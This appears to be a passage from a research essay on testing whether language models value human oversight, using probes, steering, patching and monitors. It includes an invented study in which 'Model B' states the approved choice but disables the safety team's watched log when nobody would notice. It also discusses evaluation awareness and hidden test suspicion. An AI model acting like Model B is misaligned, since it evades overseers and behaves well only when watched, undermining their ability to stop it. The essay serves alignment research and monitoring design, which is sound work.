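and the last term does not depend on the model. To find out whether the assistant registers the added content, one could ask it which party a neutral passage favours while steering, much as Zhao and colleagues asked about harm.

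The assistant carries decodable partisan information while writing neutral text, and a strong intervention can bring the partisanship back. Similarly, assistant training might teach a model to accept shutdown in ordinary chats without changing how it uses its knowledge of oversight elsewhere. Question format also matters. Tam suggests that many tests find a left-leaning bias in language models because the tests force a choice, whereas the same models give both sides when allowed to answer freely. The corrigibility vectors came from forced choices between consenting and refusing, so the preferences behind them may partly depend on that format.

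### Studies of shutdown and corrigibility directions

No published experiment appears to separate representing oversight from valuing it. The closest is Davaripour's shutdown study, in which a detector flagged most of the shutdown scenarios but steering changed very few answers.

The detector and the steering vector used different information, so these results do not establish that the model recognises shutdown without acting on it. The detector read layers 6, 10 and 18, and its inputs included scores for six concepts such as "survival" and "shutdown". The steering vector was a gradient at layer 10. Nobody changed the information that the detector read, so the study does not show whether the model uses it. The detector also treated shutdown of the model and shutdown of another process as one category, so it may detect the topic without representing who has authority over the model. Davaripour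 says that the answer labels imply no motive or desire for self-preservation.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, followed a corrigibility direction through further training. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and measured

distance ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

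where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for corrigible and non-corrigible answers. Across checkpoints, changes in this distance had a correlation of 0.65 with changes in how corrigibly the models answered (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.85).

The study did not intervene on the direction, and more training could have changed both quantities independently. The distance also measures how sharply a model distinguishes the two answers, not which one it favours, so a model could distinguish them very sharply and still always reject correction. For power-seeking, the correlation was −0.95, and Elcock and colleagues suggest that the sign may depend on how the direction or the behavioural score is defined. The distance could help monitor whether training has changed a model, but it does not measure how much the model values oversight.

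### Rival readings of an oversight direction

Suppose the invented team finds a direction that separates deferential answers from resistant ones, and that adding it makes the model accept shutdown more often. At least seven readings fit these results. For each reading, the table gives a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Reading | What the direction carries | Distinctive prediction |
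|---|---|---|
| Topic detection | The text is about oversight | The component along the direction is as high for "I will evade my overseers" as for "I will obey my overseers". |
| Agreeableness | Agreement with the user | Adding the direction makes the model accept a stranger's false claim about geography. |
| Instruction-following | There is a command to carry out | Adding it makes the model obey a command hidden in a web page that it is summarising. |
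| Expected answer | What the question's author wants to hear | After sample questions that mark resisting shutdown as correct, adding it makes resistance more likely. |
| Test recognition | The scenario is staged | Adding it makes the model more likely to call an ordinary spreadsheet request a test. |
| Deferential character | The speaker is submissive | Adding it while the model writes a story makes a servant submit to a cruel master. |
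| Valuing | Preserving oversight matters | In a routine-looking job, adding it makes the model keep a monitor running when an unauthorised user asks it to switch the monitor off, even though its task suffers. |

The prediction for valuing assumes that the direction represents how much oversight matters. If it represents only the estimate O, adding the direction could have the opposite effect, as in the database example.

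Topic detection is a likely explanation for a high probe score. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* reports that probes for harmfulness often scored misleadingly well on data like their training data, because they picked up superficial features of wording or structure. Words such as "shutdown" and "permission" could inflate an oversight probe's score in the same way. But topic detection alone would not explain why adding the direction increases acceptance.

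Agreeableness could explain that increase even if the model internally distinguishes agreement from deference. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), activations for flattering agreement and factual agreement were linearly separable, but a steering direction computed from both did not seem to affect one more than the other. Similarly, a vector made from answers that mix agreeing with the user and deferring to an authorised overseer could fail to affect one more than the other.

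A direction meant to represent oversight can also capture the model's recognition that it is being tested, because shutdown scenarios are common in safety tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise warns that a direction meant to capture evaluation awareness can also contain representations that directly influence safety behaviour. Persona matters too, since Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a separate persona direction affects whether a model expresses refusal.

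*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to language models and scored the answers by the probability of the option's label, by the probability of the whole answer and by the text the model wrote. With all three methods, answers changed considerably with the style of the prompt and the order or labels of the options. This is a reason to suspect that some measured values are artefacts of the question, though it does not show that the models were trying to guess the wanted answer.

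Several readings can be true at once. A model might value oversight even if the team's direction detects only the topic, so a failure of the last prediction would not show that the model lacks the value. A vector that mixes valuing oversight with agreeableness might make the model protect the monitor more in response to some requests and less in response to others.

### The objection to the word "valuing"

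One can object that valuing is a human attitude, which involves caring about something, endorsing reasons for it or feeling its loss. On this view, the word "valuing" suggests an inner life that no measurement of activations has established. Davaripour's caution about motives reflects part of this concern.

The functional definition doesn't depend on whether the model has an inner life. A researcher who replaces "the model values oversight" with "w is positive" will still predict that the model will give up some progress on its task to keep oversight, even when nobody would notice. Similarly, chess players say that an engine values a rook at about five pawns, and use this to predict which exchanges it will accept, without supposing that it cares about rooks.

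A model that values oversight in the functional sense has a state that tracks who can correct it, and it gives weight to that state when oversight is threatened in a new way. The definition therefore excludes a short script that restarts a monitor whenever it stops. The script also preserves oversight at some loss of speed, but it has no such state and would do nothing if someone redirected the monitor's alerts to an inbox nobody reads.

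A more practical objection is that w may not be stable enough to predict anything. If a model protected monitors but resisted retraining, or changed its choices whenever someone reworded the prompt, a single weight would mislead researchers even if everyone agreed on what "valuing" meant. A functional definition makes the weight's stability testable, because a weight estimated from some choices should predict others.

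Shen and colleagues ran a related test for ordinary human values. For each survey question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten everyday scenarios with two opposing actions. In one, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or looks for a nearby care home. The models rated how much they favoured each action, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the values they had stated in the survey. Because the models rated a fictional person's actions and did not have to act themselves, the test provides little evidence about what they would do. But it shows that a model's stated support for a value can be a poor guide even to its opinions about particular actions.

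## Evidence needed to say that a model values human oversight

A model that values oversight in the functional sense will give up some progress on its task to preserve oversight, even when nobody would notice if it were lost. The study below builds up to a test of this. The study's jobs, two models and results are invented, but the published experiments discussed alongside it are real.

The invented team gives Models A and B the job of moving customer records to a new server. The disk is nearly full, so the agent must pause either the main activity log or the backup log. A safety team with the authority to stop the agent watches one of them, and a warning light comes on if that log stops. The agent can keep the watched log running only by pausing the other one, which frees less space and leaves 10% of the records behind. In 97% of jobs where the safety team watches neither log, each model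 chooses the plan that moves every record, which shows that both normally avoid leaving records behind.

### Can a probe tell which plan preserves oversight?

The safety team watches the main log in half of the jobs and the backup log in the other half, and the plans pause each log equally often. Whether a plan preserves oversight depends on both which log the team watches and which log the plan pauses, so the probe cannot identify it from any single word. In half of the training jobs, the plan that pauses the watched log is the slower one, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting speed.

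The team records the activation at the end of each plan's description. The direction d is the difference between the mean activations for plans that preserve oversight and plans that do not, and the probe classifies each plan by applying a threshold to its activation's component along d. In both models, the probe correctly classifies 97% of new log jobs, 93% of jobs reworded by other people, and 84% of plans in new scenarios, such as postponing the agent's own retraining, compared with 50% for guessing.

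At most, this shows that a probe can decode information about oversight from this layer, including in some scenarios it wasn't trained on. If its accuracy had dropped to about 50% in the new scenarios, the probe would have learned something about logs rather than oversight.

The next step is to compare the probe with a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a probe that did worse than such a baseline. Google's Gemma 4 31B chose between two branches of a small graph, and the probe had to identify a state on the other branch from six candidates. Sion fixed the method in advance and opened the test set only once. The probe was right about both members of 2.0% of 293 matched pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline using seven features of the text and the model's own choice was right about both in 19.5% of pairs.

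In a follow-up, a better probe reached 68.8% on development data. But only two states were possible at that depth, and a control that identified the chosen state and output the other one reached 81.8%. The invented team's probe could use the same shortcut if exactly one plan in every job preserved oversight, so in some jobs the safety team watches both logs or neither.

Matched pairs can also make guessing look like knowledge. If the right answer switches between the two members of a pair, a guesser that always gives opposite answers gets both right 50% of the time, not the 25% expected from independent guesses. In Sion's simulations, such guesses passed every time when the test used 25% as the chance rate. The corrected test scored each member separately against 50% and allowed for related items.

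For the invented models, a classifier that counts words scores 50% on the crossed log jobs. In the new scenarios, the probe scores 84%, compared with 66% for a text encoder, or 71% when the encoder is also given the model's choice. The team can now say that the information is easier to read from the activations than with these baselines. A better text encoder could overturn this, because everything in the activations comes from the prompt and the model's weights.

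### Swaps between matched jobs

The researchers take 200 pairs of jobs that differ only in which log the safety team watches, and copy the activations at the plan descriptions from one run into the other. If the model uses what it stores there about oversight, it should switch to pausing the other log. Copying the whole activation switches 64% of choices, and copying only the component along d switches 47%. In jobs where the sales team watches a log but cannot stop the agent, copying that component changes only 6% of choices.

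For a limited set of jobs, these results justify the claim that the model's stored information about the safety team's ability to stop it causally affects its answer about which log it would pause. If swapping along d had a larger effect than patching the whole state, the swap may be working through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. The claim would also fail if another variable explained the same switches. One such variable is whether anyone at all is watching the model, but the sales-team jobs make that explanation unlikely.

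### Adding and removing the direction

The team next adds d at the plan that pauses the watched log and subtracts it at the other plan. As in the database example, this should make a model that values oversight more willing to pause the watched log. The models keep the watched log running in 30% of jobs, down from 80%. With the signs reversed, they keep it running in 95%.

Removing d at every layer lowers the share to 52%. If only d encoded which plan preserves oversight, removing it should bring the share close to 3%, the rate at which the models choose the slower plan when no oversight is at stake. Other directions probably encode some of this information too.

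Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose either of two signals, p or q, is enough to produce a behaviour. Turning p on produces the behaviour, but turning p off makes no difference while q is on. If the behaviour instead requires both signals, turning p off always stops it, but turning p on has no effect while q is off.

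In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that the two tests can disagree. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals in general, such as declining a harmless question because the prompt says to refuse everything. For each kind, they extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 contrasting pairs. They counted an intervention as successful only if it produced or suppressed refusal and left the answer coherent.

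For harmful requests, a single direction was enough to both produce and suppress refusal. For general refusal in Llama, however, the effect of adding directions extracted by one method levelled off at about three, and removing even five was ineffective in all four test settings. In Qwen, removing directions changed general refusals but also made many answers incoherent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex structure, though their method suggests another possible explanation. They measured the directions for harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for general refusal at the end of a finished answer, when the model had already refused or helped. Adding a direction that records a past refusal might trigger a new one, even if that direction isn't what normally causes refusals. They also searched for the best layer and strength when adding directions,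 but removed them over a fixed range of layers.

If adding d had changed the models' stated choices but removing it had not, the hypothetical team could have called d only a control handle. Because removing d also changes those choices, the team can say that they depend partly on d, provided that removing other directions has less effect. Joshi and colleagues point out that a necessary component need not be the only one, so the result would not show that d is the only oversight direction.

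### What a null result leaves open

If removing d had instead changed nothing, the models might still use d. The removal may have been incomplete, as can happen in amnesic probing, and a model can also recover while writing.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while the team steered it toward body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a better answer with the steering still on. It restarted like this and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

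A rate of 3.8% is too low to explain why a vector has no effect at all. But the figure counts only explicit recoveries, so it leaves out any return to the question that the output doesn't mention. It also depends on the prompt, rising to 14.8% when the team told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

A model can recover without detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic text as the start of its own answer, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Continuations under steering scored 8.7 out of 100 with no opening text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may simply be more useful than the ordinary text, or the model may have some internal means of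 resisting the steering.

The experiments steered toward irrelevant subjects rather than safety concepts, so it is unknown how often a model would recover from a vector that affects its judgement of oversight. The hypothetical team should score the model's first action as well as its last, and check whether the change along direction d persists in later layers.

It should also show that its method can detect an effect where one exists. In another of Sion's experiments, a probe found nothing about the unchosen branch, but it also identified a state on the chosen branch only 39.9% of the time. This positive control fell below the 80% threshold set in advance, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, the probe reached 88.6% on the chosen branch and 52.1% on the unchosen branch, where guessing would give 50%. The second null result is more informative,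 though its confidence interval extends to 55.7% and it concerns only that probe. For d, a positive control could be removing the direction for the plans' relative speed.

### Controls at equal strength and checks for side effects

As controls, the invented team applies 20 random vectors and 20 vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, all with the same length as the oversight vector and at the same tokens. The unrelated vectors guard against effects like that of the bookshelf vector in GLM-5. The oversight vector lowers the share of jobs in which the models keep the watched log by 50 percentage points, while the random vectors change it by no more than 3 points and the unrelated vectors by no more than 14. Removing d lowers the share by 28 points, compared with at most 5 for any of the control directions.

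Even with these controls, related concepts could still explain the result. The team tests vectors for politeness and agreement with the user, which change the share by 9 and 12 points. It does not test a vector for the concept of being noticed.

Capability checks must distinguish whether steering changed the model's judgement or confused it. If steering changed its judgement, the answer to "Could the safety team still stop you?" should change, but the answer to "Which log does the safety team watch?" should not. Under steering, the first answer changes in 71% of jobs, and the second is correct in 96%, compared with 98% without steering.

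The models comply with only 2% of plainly harmful requests, so a fall would be hard to detect. The team therefore adds jailbreaks that succeed 30% of the time without steering and 31% with it. The refusal rate for harmless requests stays at 1%.

The evidence now supports the claim that the models' judgement about oversight affects which plan they say they would choose. A drop in comprehension or a general change in willingness to comply would have been a simpler explanation. Both models appear to value oversight.

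### Actions with a cost that nobody would notice

So far, the models have only named the log they would pause, and the warning light has always worked. The team now gives them simulated tools to carry out their choice. In half of the jobs the light is broken, so the safety team would not know that it had lost the ability to stop the agent. The table shows how often each model keeps the watched log running when doing so leaves 10% of the records behind.

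| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| States a choice, light works | 80% | 80% |
| Acts, light works | 78% | 79% |
| States a choice, light broken | 76% | 72% |
| Acts, light broken | 74% | 9% |

With 200 jobs per cell, sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way for the larger figures. Model B's drop to 9% is much larger than that. The model still gives the approved answer when asked, perhaps because it gives up nothing by doing so and someone will read the answer, but it pauses the watched log when nobody would find out.

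Model B's earlier results were all correct. The model represents whether the safety team can stop it, and this representation affects its stated choices. But concluding that it values oversight would have been a mistake, because in every earlier job, losing oversight also meant being noticed. A control vector for being noticed might have revealed this overlap sooner.

Model A's actions depend on the representation even with the light broken. Swapping the component along d changes 45% of its actions in these jobs, and 3% of Model B's. The team also varies the cost. Model A keeps the watched log in 88% of jobs when this leaves 5% of the records behind, 74% at 10%, 51% at 20% and 18% at 40%. It is therefore roughly indifferent at 20%. In the earlier formula, this is the point where

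w × (difference in O between the plans) = value of the lost task progress.

In these jobs, Model A gives up task progress so that the safety team can still stop it, even when it is told that nobody would notice. That claim fails if Model A does not believe the scenario, because it may suspect that researchers are watching and behave well for them.

A model may suspect a test even if its transcript never mentions one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The invented team can use such descriptions to look for suspicion in Model A. It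 should also make the jobs more realistic and see whether the 74% holds.

### Other jobs and personas

The last step is to test whether Model A's tendency extends beyond disk space and logs. In one new kind of job, the agent can save time by postponing its own retraining, and in another by approving its own code changes. The team also gives the model two personas, a hurried contractor and a boastful trader. Neither description mentions supervision, because telling a persona to resist it would mainly test whether the model obeys the prompt. The table shows how often Model A preserves oversight when doing so hinders the job to a similar degree and nobody would notice if it didn't.

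| Persona | Logs | Retraining | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 74% | 70% | 72% |
| Hurried contractor | 66% | 61% | 68% |
| Boastful trader | 31% | 24% | 35% |

The team found d using only the log jobs, but swapping the component along d also changes 38% of the assistant's choices about retraining and 41% of its choices about code. The same internal state therefore appears to contribute to choices in all three kinds of job.

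The team can now say that Model A, as the default assistant or the contractor, values oversight in the functional sense across these jobs. The trader's results show that this is not true of Model A in every persona. The narrower claim would need revision if the assistant gave up oversight in a new kind of job where keeping it required a similar sacrifice, or if further training changed the model.

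### How far published claims go beyond their evidence

Two position papers from 2026 suggest that interpretability papers often use causal language without evidence of this kind. Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims they examined were worded too strongly, based on classifications by Claude Opus 4.5 with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, then classified the same 186 claims. The share they classified as worded too strongly ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and was 41.9% for Opus 4.5.

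The audit is fair evidence that strong wording is common, but it doesn't establish an exact rate. The largest mismatches, such as describing a probe's result as what a model "encodes", made up 12.4% of claims. The classification ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Agreement on the strength of claims was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 the team had set in advance. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers.

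Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. None of the papers had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Three did so in part. Only two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and the main purpose of both was to show how such methods fail.

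The ten papers were chosen deliberately, and one person coded them. Two people then coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found that 19 or 26 of the 30 used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

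Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section, and they treat this finding as robust. But readers cannot tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section, so only the ten-paper audit supports the finding. The audit is enough to show that well-known papers omit these sections, but not how common the omission is.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should

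1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only an association
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim
3. list the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it
5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if key assumptions failed.

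They borrow the practice from econometrics, where researchers still dispute causal claims but state their assumptions so that others can challenge them. For the invented study, the list might include the following.

| Assumption | Test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched jobs differ only in who can stop the agent. | Repeat the swaps with watchers who have no authority. | The effect may come from being watched. |
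| The swap uses a pathway that is active in ordinary runs. | Compare it with whole-state patching. | The direction controls the choice but may not normally guide it. |
| The model treats lost records as a cost. | See what it chooses when no oversight is at stake. | Keeping the watched log gives no evidence of valuing. |
| The model believes that nobody will notice. | Vary the realism and look for unspoken suspicion. | It may be acting for the researchers' approval. |

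A list like this would have exposed Model B's problem early, because the first assumption is false as long as the warning light works. Disclosure helps less with assumptions nobody has thought of. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that authors could fill such sections with boilerplate, and want reviewers to check for real tests. Papers that make no causal claim would be exempt.

### When prediction is enough

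A probe can be useful for monitoring whether or not the model uses the information that the probe reads, just as a sailor can act on a falling barometer even though it does not cause the storm. Suppose a probe flags 95% of the runs in which an agent is about to disable oversight and 1% of all other runs. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 100,000 runs the probe flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. A company able to review about 1,100 runs can therefore stop most of the dangerous ones.

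Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved toward practical aims of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the DeepMind team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They judge progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress toward a safety goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. The team wants monitors that inspect activations directly, because models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so reading their output may catch fewer problems.

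Even Joshi and colleagues, who want causal claims stated precisely, praise the wording of a paper on probes in production. The paper reports where the probes worked and where they failed to generalise, without making claims about what the model represents.

Proponents of the causal reading object to relying on proxy tasks alone, because a probe's success on them shows little about how it will perform under other conditions unless that success rules out explanations that would not hold there. The DeepMind team ran into this problem when it expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to new data, and they mostly did not. But a causal account would not have guaranteed success either, since a variable the model uses can still be hard to read in unfamiliar text, so both sides would have to test the probe on new data.

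The pragmatic defence does not cover explanations of why a model acts as it does. Nanda and colleagues present the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of their approach. When Anthropic subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector, the model's measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues write that the model had been deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass its tests. This claim is about the model's reasons, so it needs the controls that a monitor can do without. Lindsey plans to investigate the causes of misbehaviour as well as monitor for it, and these investigations often depend on knowing what drove a model's decision.

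Monitoring can fail if it relies on the wrong explanation. A monitor trained while the warning light worked would learn that Model B usually keeps the watched log running when the safety team depends on it. If the light were broken, predictions based on that pattern would be wrong in 91% of jobs. Adding such jobs to the training data could fix the monitor without a causal explanation, but someone would first have to suspect that being noticed affected Model B's behavior.
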